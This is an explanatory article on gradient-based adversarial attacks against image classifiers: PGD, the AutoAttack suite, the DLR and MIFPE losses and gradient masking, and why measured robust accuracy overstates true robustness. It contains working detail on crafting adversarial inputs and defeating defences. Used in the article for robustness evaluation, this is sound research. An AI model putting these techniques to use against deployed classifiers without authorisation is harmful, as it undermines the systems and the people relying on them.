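# Gradient-based adversarial attacks and the reliability of robustness estimates for deep models

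## What does a robust accuracy figure measure, and in which direction can it be wrong?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. The subject took shape in 2013, when Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group independently found that small, deliberate changes to an input could make trained classifiers err. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Szegedy's group called these altered inputs adversarial examples.

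Researchers have since proposed many defences, and they usually report how well a defence works as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This number depends on the attack as well as the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon refuted most papers proposing defences, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluating robustness.

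### The model and the attacker

A classifier takes an input, gives each class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. Much of the work on robustness uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values, so the model receives the image as a list of 3,072 numbers.

A loss function turns the scores into a single number that measures how badly the model does on an input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, equals log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), where z_y is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the other classes. The loss is close to zero when the correct class scores far above the others, and it grows as that gap shrinks. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. To decide how to change the image,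 the attacker usually uses the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of the image's 3,072 colour values increases.

The threat model defines how far the attacker may go. Carlini and colleagues describe it as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, since an unrestricted attacker can replace the whole image. In the most studied case on CIFAR-10, the attacker's goal is any wrong answer, and the attacker may change all 3,072 colour values in an image at once, each by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. This is called an "L-infinity" limit of 8/255. An adversarial example is then an image that lies within this limit of a test image and that the model misclassifies.

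The standard assumption is that the attacker has white-box access, meaning knowledge of the whole model, including its weights and gradients. Many real attackers know less than this. Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a designer cannot count on keeping secret how a defence works, and that a model that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, whereas the reverse does not hold.

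### Why an attack gives an upper estimate

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly in every permitted version. If the model misclassifies the original image, that image counts as a failure, because the original is one of the permitted versions.

Nobody can carry out this examination directly, because a single CIFAR-10 image can have as many as 17^3072 permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits, even if colour values may take only whole steps. Sampling works well for ordinary accuracy but is of little use for finding a worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. Exact calculation is also hard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single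 layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

An attack is a search for one bad version among all these. If it finds one, the matter is settled for that image, and anyone can check the result by measuring the change and running the model. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. The images that survive an attack are therefore a mixture:

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images that could be broken but were not

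The last term cannot be negative, so the measured figure can only be too high. How much too high depends on the attack. The simplest attack leaves the image unchanged, so the resulting "robust accuracy" is the clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on unaltered images. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, a 2021 paper on a different threat model, starts with clean accuracy as an upper bound and then runs an attack to lower the bound.

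Rounding complicates this slightly. Computers run networks in finite-precision arithmetic, so the class assigned to an image almost exactly on the border between two classes may depend on the software. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier rounds of the contest accepted supposed adversarial examples that exceeded the limits by a small tolerance. In principle, one program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would be scored as correct. The 2026 rules require the altered input to respect its limits exactly, and the organisers rerun the network on it in a fixed software environment. An evaluator who skips such checks may count attacks that broke the limits as successes and report too low a figure, but rechecking the saved images will usually expose the error.

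RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. In *VanillaBench* (2026), Bunzel counted 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. This result shows that the model misclassifies at least 24.72% of the test images, either in their original form or in some permitted altered version. It does not prove that the model is robust on the other 75.28%, so the published figure is an upper bound on its robust accuracy on the test set.

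### Certificates and the gap below the attack

To certify an image is to prove that no permitted change alters the model's answer. One inexpensive method, interval bound propagation, starts from the range that each colour value may occupy, works out the range that each unit in the first layer can reach, and carries on layer by layer to the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image is safe. But the calculated ranges are wider than the real ones, and the excess grows with depth, so the method also fails on many images that are in fact safe. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, stress that a failure of this kind does not imply that an adversarial example exists. The share of images both correct and certified is thus a lower bound:

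certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack depends heavily on how the network was trained. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network for certification. They certified 35.84% of the images at 8/255, and 36.69% withstood AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so AutoAttack can have missed at most 0.85% of the images. A network of the same architecture trained on adversarial examples scored higher under AutoAttack, at 41.99%, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, and they put its certified accuracy at roughly zero. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, likewise certified none of the first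 500 test images for an adversarially trained network that scored 41.62% under AutoAttack.

For the adversarially trained networks, the proven range runs from about 0% to about 42%. Croce and colleagues think the upper bound, which comes from attacks, is typically much closer to the true value, because certificates often badly understate robustness when certification played no part in training. The midpoint would therefore be a poor estimate, and their leaderboard lists only upper estimates for the same reason. Their judgement is reasonable for ordinary networks that many people have attacked in many ways, but it rests on experience with attacks, not proof.

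Certifying every input would solve this problem, but it takes too much computation. Most of these networks consist of units that pass on a positive value and replace a negative one with zero. An exact verifier may have to consider both states of every unit that the permitted changes could flip, and 50 such units already give about 10^15 combinations. Good verifiers rule out most combinations early, but in the worst case the running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image for a seven-layer network. The VNN-COMP organisers cap the time for every problem they set. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

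Other kinds of certificate avoid this drawback but have their own. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. It works with any base model, but its guarantee is probabilistic and needs so many samples that, as Mangal and colleagues report, researchers typically test it on 1% of the ImageNet validation set. A Lipschitz network has a known constant L that limits how fast its scores can change. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, no score can move by more than Lε, so the gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most 2Lε, and the answer cannot change if the gap is larger than that. Brau and colleagues point out that this certificate requires only a single run of the model, but the designer has to build the network around the constraint from the start. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes a Lipschitz architecture that scales to billions of parameters, so size alone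 is no longer the barrier, but this does not help an existing network of a conventional design. Among the methods that Melis and colleagues compared at 8/255, the best certified accuracy was 40.39%, from a Lipschitz network called SortNet. The gap between that and the 75.28% at the top of the leaderboard is a fair indication of how much of the reported robustness is still supported only by failed attacks.

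### Combining attacks image by image

Evaluators rarely rely on one attack, and they can combine the results incorrectly. Suppose a model correctly classifies 850 of 1,000 test images. Attack A causes the model to misclassify 300 of these and attack B causes it to misclassify 280, and 200 images are in both groups.

| | A breaks | A fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B breaks** | 200 | 80 | 280 |
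| **B fails** | 100 | 470 | 570 |
| **Total** | 300 | 550 | 850 |

Attack A alone leaves 550 images correctly classified, a robust accuracy of 55%, and attack B alone leaves 570, or 57%. An image is vulnerable if either attack breaks it. Counting the 200 images that both break only once, the two attacks together break 300 + 280 − 200 = 380. That leaves 470 images and a combined robust accuracy of 47%, eight points lower than with A alone.

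The average of the two separate figures, 56%, is the accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the two attacks for each image at random, with equal probability. It is not a worst case, because an attacker with access to both attacks would try both. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) makes this objection to the ranking of defences by average result in DEEPSEC, a system for comparing attacks and defences.

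The combined figure also cannot be calculated from the separate ones. It would be 27% if A and B had broken entirely different images, and 55% if A had broken every image that B broke. An evaluator therefore has to record the results for each image. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result over all attacks for each input, then averaging over inputs. AutoAttack does this with less computation by running each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

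The order of operations can change which defence looks better. Suppose a second model also classifies 850 images correctly, and A and B both break the same 320. It scores 53% under each attack, lower than the first model under either one, but its combined figure is also 53%, which is six points higher than the first model's.

### Three sources of error

A robust accuracy figure may overstate a model's robustness because the threat model is too narrow, the gradients are wrong, or the search for adversarial examples fails, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

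A narrow threat model is the one fault that a better attack within it cannot fix. The figure may be accurate for changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel and still be a poor guide to robustness against other changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, across ten RobustBench models tested under several kinds of limit, worst-case robustness was on average 23.5 points below the L-infinity figure. The models trained for L-infinity were consistently weakest against L1 attacks, which restrict the total change and so allow a few pixels to change a lot. A certificate does not solve this problem, because it covers only the same stated limit. Such a result does not refute a defence that claimed only L-infinity robustness, and Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack meant to refute a claim must stay within that claim's threat model. They still think the narrow test is worth running, because a model that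 fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A limit can also be too generous, which makes the figure misleadingly low. The DEEPSEC experiments allowed changes of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Carlini pointed out is enough to turn any image solid grey.

An otherwise sound attack can fail because of gradient masking, in which the gradients it receives do not lead to the adversarial examples that exist. Running the same search for longer may not help. Because of this danger, Croce and colleagues barred from their leaderboard models whose input gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input.

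The search for adversarial examples can also fail, even when the gradients are correct and the threat model is apt. It may stop too early or get stuck at a poor solution, or the program may contain a bug. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attack programs by how close each came to the combined best result of all the tested attacks, with 100% as a perfect match. One automatic version of PGD (projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the input gradient in small steps) scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The team traced such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function.

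## How do PGD and AutoAttack search for adversarial inputs?

PGD starts at or near the original image and takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the permitted region, the attack moves the image back to the nearest permitted version. AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, followed by two attacks that work differently. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the suite in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* after tracing many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

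### The PGD update

Write xₖ for the altered image after k steps, y for the correct class, and L for the loss. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, one step of PGD is

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

Here ∇L is the input gradient and η is the step size. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every colour value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full η, however small the gradient. Under an L-infinity limit, which applies to each colour value separately, this is the quickest way to raise the loss, to a first approximation. Under an L2 limit, which restricts the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, attackers instead use the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. P is the projection, which for an L-infinity limit clips each colour value to within ε of the original and then to the valid range.

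An evaluator has to choose the attack's starting point, step size, number of steps, number of restarts and loss. The attack can start at the original image or at a random permitted version of it. A random start helps when the gradient at the original image is flat or misleading. With restarts, the attack runs from several random points, and the evaluator counts the image as broken if any run succeeds.

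The step size and the number of steps determine how far the attack can move. PGD can go from the original image to the edge of an 8/255 limit in four steps of 2/255, but it needs 80 steps of 0.1/255. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the model, and extra steps often help little. Croce and Hein found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and very small steps gave no better final result. They therefore consider the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

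The attacker needs a loss because the real goal, a wrong answer, is all or nothing and has no useful gradient.

### Two steps by hand

Consider a model with two classes and an image of only two pixels. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to the pixels, measured in colour steps, with a limit of 8 in either direction and a step size of 5. Suppose that the correct class leads the wrong one by

m = 1.5 − 0.2d₁ + 0.1d₂ − 0.03d₁d₂

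The model classifies the input correctly when m is positive. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so raising the loss means lowering m.

At the original image, the lead m is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. Increasing d₁ there lowers m at a rate of 0.2 per colour step, and increasing d₂ raises it at a rate of 0.1. PGD therefore moves to (5, −5), where m is 0.75 and the loss is 0.39.

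At this point the two rates of change are −0.2 + 0.15 = −0.05 and 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the attack now increases both pixels, including the one it has just reduced. The second step moves to (10, 0), and the projection returns it to (8, 0). The lead there is 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 and the loss is 0.74, so the model gives the wrong answer and the image counts as broken.

An attack that took one step of 8 would have ended at (8, −8), where the lead is still 1.02, and recorded the image as robust. The first gradient was correct at the original image, but its direction for the second pixel became wrong once the first pixel had changed.

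### Stalling and overshooting

A fixed step size can be too large or too small for a given image. Suppose that changing one pixel by +3 maximizes the loss, and that the model misclassifies the image only when the change is between +2.5 and +3.5. With a step size of 5, an attack that starts from zero alternates between +5 and zero and never lands in that range. With a step size of 0.1, it moves toward the range but has only reached +2 after 20 steps.

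Croce and Hein tested this on adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They ran 1,000 iterations of PGD with each of seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. With every step size, the runs tended to level off at a lower loss than an adaptive version reached. In a wider comparison, the best fixed step size also varied from model to model, so a step size chosen in advance will make the attack weak on some models.

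### Vanishing gradients

The cross-entropy loss has a separate problem. Its input gradient is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where zᵢ is the score, or logit, of class i, pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to that class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. As the model becomes confident, 1 − p_y and all the pᵢ shrink towards zero. With two classes, a lead of 10 gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.000045, and a lead of 50 gives it about 2 × 10⁻²². PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm in itself. But a computer working in single precision, the usual 32-bit format, stores e⁻ᵐ as exactly zero once the lead passes about 103. The sign of zero is zero, and the attack stops moving.

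A model can have such large leads without being any harder to fool. Multiplying both scores of the two-pixel model by 200 changes none of its predictions, because the higher score stays higher. The model still misclassifies the image at (8, 0), now with a lead of −20. But at the original image the lead is now 300 and the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD stays where it started and the image is counted as robust. A random start helps only if it lands where the unscaled lead is below about 0.52.

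Croce and Hein found a real example in a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon et al., 2019), where nearly all entries of the cross-entropy gradient were zero. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, the same PGD attack estimated robustness much more accurately. Without this correction, even their improved version of PGD, when used with cross-entropy, left 79.67% of the test images correctly classified, close to the clean accuracy of 81.30%. The full AutoAttack suite left 40.22%, near the 43.17% reported in the original paper, so this flaw would have badly misled only an evaluator who relied on cross-entropy.

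### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack has no settings to tune. Croce and Hein fixed these budgets for every model:

| Order | Attack | Information used | Budget for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | 1 run of 100 steps |
| 2 | APGD with targeted DLR loss | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| 4 | Square Attack | Scores only | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

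An image that no attack breaks thus goes through up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further runs of the model, while an image broken early skips the remaining attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four attacks in the same order. In the software instructions for RobustBench, Croce and colleagues show a run of the first two stages on 50 images, 46 of which the model classified correctly. APGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of the 46, and APGD with an untargeted DLR loss broke one of the remaining 27, leaving a robust accuracy of 52%. A simple PGD attack on the same 50 images had left a robust accuracy of 58%.

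**APGD** (Auto-PGD) replaces the fixed step size with a rule. The first step size is 2ε, large enough to carry a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. The attack also has momentum: each update gives a weight of 0.75 to the new gradient step and adds a quarter of the previous movement. At set checkpoints the attack then decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 steps these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Either of two conditions triggers a halving:

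- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

Each time the attack halves its step size, it resumes from the best point found so far. The long early periods with large steps let it explore the whole permitted region, and the shorter later periods refine the best candidate. Because the checkpoints are set as fractions of the total number of iterations, a longer run also explores for longer.

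Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It lost mainly on those where the largest step size, 2ε, worked best for PGD. They suspect that the gradients of these networks are so unhelpful that PGD with huge steps works as a kind of informed random search. Averaged over all the networks, robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best single version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%, so on average the loss mattered far more than the step-size rule.

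**The DLR loss** (difference of logits ratio) removes the dependence on scale:

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The maximum runs over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 3 and the others score 1 and 0, the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −0.67. Multiplying all the scores by 100 or adding a constant to them leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive when the model errs. An older alternative, the Carlini–Wagner loss, uses only the numerator. It avoids the exponentials that make cross-entropy vanish, but it still grows when the scores are scaled up. On individual networks it did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

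AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries to raise the score of one chosen wrong class t above that of the correct class:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong class. An untargeted attack tends to move toward whichever wrong class is closest at the moment, even if another would be easier to reach within the limit. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and the larger ImageNet photographs, the targeted attack gave a lower robustness estimate than five untargeted restarts for 35 of 36 models. In one case it lowered the estimate from 48.41% to 35.93%.

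**FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary attack) searches for the smallest change that produces an error, and the image counts as broken if that change is within the limit. At each step, the attack replaces the curved boundary between two classes with a flat approximation and moves toward the nearest point on it. In the two-pixel example, the lead is 1.5 and its rates of change are −0.2 and 0.1. If both pixels move by s in the useful directions, the flat approximation predicts that the lead will fall by 0.3s, so s = 5 should be enough. The true lead at (5, −5) is still 0.75, so the attack recalculates from there. FAB uses the gradients of the scores themselves, which do not vanish when the model is confident. Its untargeted version needs the gradient of every class's score at every step, which takes too much memory for datasets with hundreds of classes. AutoAttack therefore runs the targeted version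 against nine classes, as it does for DLR.

**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square patch of the image, runs the model, and keeps the change only if the scores move toward a wrong classification. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. This is slower than following a good gradient, but it can succeed when the gradients are useless.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

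Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, using the original models where available and otherwise retraining them with the released code. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49. The estimate fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. AutoAttack, with gradients averaged over repeated runs, also lowered all nine figures they checked for randomised defences.

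The corrections changed which defences looked best. Among the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, adversarial interpolation training had the highest published robust accuracy, 68.7%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%. A network that Madry's group had trained on PGD examples two years earlier fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, which put it ahead.

Targeted APGD with the DLR loss was the strongest of the four attacks. On its own, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. But each of the four failed badly on at least one model. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five CIFAR-10 networks, including those on which each attack did worst relative to the others.

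| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Madry) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Modified training loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
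| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

For the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point. For each of the other four networks, their results differ by more than 38 points, so relying on a single attack is risky. An evaluator who used only the cross-entropy attack on the network trained with a modified loss would have reported 89.48% robust accuracy for a model with no measurable robustness. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps when the set of largest activations changes. Its gradients are therefore of little help in finding adversarial inputs, and FAB found none. Square Attack was the most effective, and with twice as many queries and ten restarts it reduced robust accuracy much further, to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

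On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks for almost every model, so the gradient attacks alone can substantially overestimate robustness even for networks that classify small images of digits. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench in 2026

AutoAttack is still widely used, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, but some researchers shorten it to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, tested only a fixed quarter of the CIFAR images, and reported figures about half a point above the leaderboard's.

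RobustBench now gives two robust accuracy figures for each model, one from AutoAttack and one from the strongest known evaluation, and ranks models by the second. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 was a large adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16, with 73.71% on both measures. The second-place model, which adds an operator called MeanSparse to that network, has the AutoAttack figure of 75.28% quoted earlier. APGD reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10% once the evaluators replaced the operator with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. MeanSparse had appeared to add about 1.6 points of robustness, but under the better attack the model was slightly less robust than the network without it. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of correction lowered a MeanSparse model's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.66% of the network it was built on.

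For 82 of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, the best known robust accuracy is the same as AutoAttack's estimate. For another 12, it is lower by less than 0.4 points. It is lower by more than two points for the other four: two MeanSparse models, a neural ODE that dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%, and the k-winners-take-all network, which dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%. This is encouraging for conventional networks, although an unchanged figure may also mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack. RobustBench invites such attempts, partly to discourage designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack. Bunzel found that the newest CIFAR-10 models on the list date from 2024, so it is also becoming dated.

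### Floating-point error and the MIFPE loss

DLR avoids the vanishing gradient, but its untargeted form depends on at most four scores, so it ignores most of the classes. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, proposed a way to keep cross-entropy and all its classes. They began with the gap Δ between the two highest scores. The cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero when Δ exceeds about 16.6 in half precision, 103.3 in single precision and 744.4 in double precision. In the neural level sets network, most gaps are far above the single-precision threshold, and many are in the thousands. But in two other networks whose robustness PGD also overestimated, no gap exceeded about 10, so underflow could not have caused those overestimates.

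Yu and Xu attributed the remaining overestimation to rounding. They calculated the relative error of the gradient for different leads and found that it was smallest near a lead of 1 and grew in both directions. An attack that approaches the class boundary drives the lead towards zero, where the relative error rises again. Their MIFPE loss (for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors") therefore rescales the scores before each gradient calculation:

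MIFPE = cross-entropy(T · z / Δ, y), with T = 1

The program treats Δ as a fixed number when it differentiates, so the division changes only the scale. Multiplying the original scores by 200 also multiplies Δ by 200, so the two factors cancel.

Yu and Xu compared the losses on 19 CIFAR-10 networks at perturbation limits of about 8/255, using PGD with 100 steps, momentum and a shrinking step size. MIFPE gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy by 0.9 to 39.1 points (median 2.6), and lower than untargeted DLR by 0.5 to 5.0 points (median about 0.95). It never went below the lowest robust accuracy on RobustBench, but it always came within 0.6 points with a small fraction of the computation. For TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, robust accuracy was 53.22% with MIFPE, 55.21% with cross-entropy, 54.11% with DLR and 53.08% in the best known evaluation. MIFPE can also replace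 the losses inside AutoAttack. In the one test of this that Yu and Xu reported, robust accuracy fell from 40.22% to 39.89%. They label the network in that test as TRADES, but the numbers match the neural level sets network.

There is strong evidence that underflow makes PGD overestimate robustness, because dividing the logits by a constant fixes the problem. The evidence that rounding contributes is weaker. Yu and Xu repeated their tests in half, single and double precision, and PGD's estimate hardly changed. Rounding error is about four trillion times smaller in double precision than in half precision, so the estimate should have been lower in double precision if rounding had caused the overestimation.

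Rescaling also changes the direction of the attack, even in exact arithmetic. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the cross-entropy gradient gives the second class about 2.7 times the weight of the third. After MIFPE divides the scores by 2, the gap between the top two, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The attack then gives relatively more weight to classes other than the runner-up, which may explain much of the gain on networks without underflow. Yu and Xu found that attacks grew stronger as more classes contributed to the gradient, which fits this explanation.

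Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed T = 1 with a value recalculated at every step. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, they bound the relative error of the important part of the gradient by

error ≤ e_max / ( c(1 − p₁) · |∇(z₍₂₎ − z₍₁₎)| ), with c = t/Δ

Here e_max depends on the number format, and p₁ is the probability of the leading class after rescaling. The best t maximizes c(1 − p₁). With two classes, this factor equals t/(Δ(1 + eᵗ)) and peaks at t ≈ 1.28. It is within 4% of its maximum at t = 1, but only about 1/600 of the maximum at t = 10. The older choice of t = 1 was therefore nearly optimal with two classes, and the measured improvement is correspondingly small. On the CIFAR-10 networks under an L-infinity limit, the new loss, T-MIFPE, lowered the estimates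 by at most 0.19 points compared with MIFPE. It did slightly worse than MIFPE on two ImageNet networks.

An attack with a better loss can still miss many adversarial inputs. In Yu and colleagues' 2025 comparison, one network had been trained with MMA, a method that tries to push the decision boundary away from each training image. The T-MIFPE loss reduced its robust accuracy to 47.05%, only 0.64 points lower than plain cross-entropy did, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%. Croce and Hein's results for another MMA network suggest the reason. Untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left that network with 50.26% robust accuracy, and targeting each wrong class in turn reduced this to 41.74%. Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so the seven-point gap between T-MIFPE and AutoAttack probably comes from the choice of target class, which more accurate gradients cannot correct.

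## Why does an inaccurate gradient make a model look robust?

PGD under an L-infinity limit uses only the signs of the gradient, so an error affects the attack only if it flips a sign. Some signs affect the loss much more than others. If a few of the important ones are wrong, every step can lower the loss instead of raising it, and the evaluator then counts the image as robust.

### The gain from one step

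Let g be the true gradient at the current image and ĝ the gradient that the attack receives. With step size η, a PGD step changes colour value i by η · sign(ĝᵢ). To a first approximation, the loss changes by the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the true slope:

gain ≈ η Σ gᵢ · sign(ĝᵢ) = η ( Σ |gᵢ| where the signs agree − Σ |gᵢ| where they disagree )

A gradient entry that the attack receives as zero adds nothing to the sum. Because the sum has a separate term for each input value, an attacker can work out the signs piece by piece. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) used this property to build an attack in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*.

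Suppose a model has four inputs and the true gradient is (4, 1, 1, 1). If an attack changes each input by η and gets all four signs right, the loss rises by 7η. If only the first sign is wrong, the loss changes by (−4 + 1 + 1 + 1)η = −η, so it falls even though three of the four signs are right. If only the first sign is right, the loss changes by (4 − 1 − 1 − 1)η = η, so it rises. The share of correct signs is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack will work.

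Taking more steps does not help if the same sign is wrong each time. Suppose the slopes are the same throughout the permitted region, the limit is 8 and the step size is 2. After four steps from the original input, the attack reaches (−8, 8, 8, 8), where the loss is 8 lower than at the start. The projection cancels every later step. A run from a random starting point ends at the same corner after at most eight steps, so restarts do not help either. The best permitted change, (8, 8, 8, 8), would have raised the loss by 56.

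*Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. A 400-step PGD attack with a large perturbation limit defeated every model except Hyperprior, whose apparent robustness the paper attributes to gradient masking.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors in the gradient weaken an attack much less than systematic ones, because they tend to cancel out. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a single sign step. They used the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the input values and chose the other signs at random. The classifier still got more than 60% of the images wrong.

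About half of the random signs are right by luck, so roughly 60% of all signs were correct, a smaller share than in the four-input example. But an ImageNet image of the size Ilyas and his colleagues discuss has 268,203 input values. If all the slopes were equally large, the 20% set correctly would add about 53,600 units of gain, while the random signs would typically add or subtract less than 500. They concluded that an estimated gradient needs a sufficiently large inner product with the true one. For a sign step, that inner product is the sum above.

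Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. An attack with the correct signs for only the 30% of input values with the largest gradient components achieved a misclassification rate of about 70%. An attack can therefore succeed with a very rough gradient, as long as the errors are not concentrated in the large components and do not recur in the same direction at every step.

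### Three kinds of gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sorts the causes of gradient masking into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. The paper uses "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design rather than masking a network learns in training.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, usually because of an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. A rounded value stays constant until the input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. That zero is correct, but it does not help an attacker whose steps are long enough to cross a threshold. For such an attacker, the g in the formula should be the average slope over the whole step rather than the slope at a single point.

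Numerical instability can also shatter gradients, as with the vanishing cross-entropy gradient described earlier. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this in ordinary networks trained on voting data, which often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1. The gradients were zero, and a modified DLR loss solved the problem. (The standard form needs at least three classes.)

**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use randomness, such as resizing each image by a random amount. An attack that computes the gradient for one random draw may find a change to the image that fools the model only for that draw.

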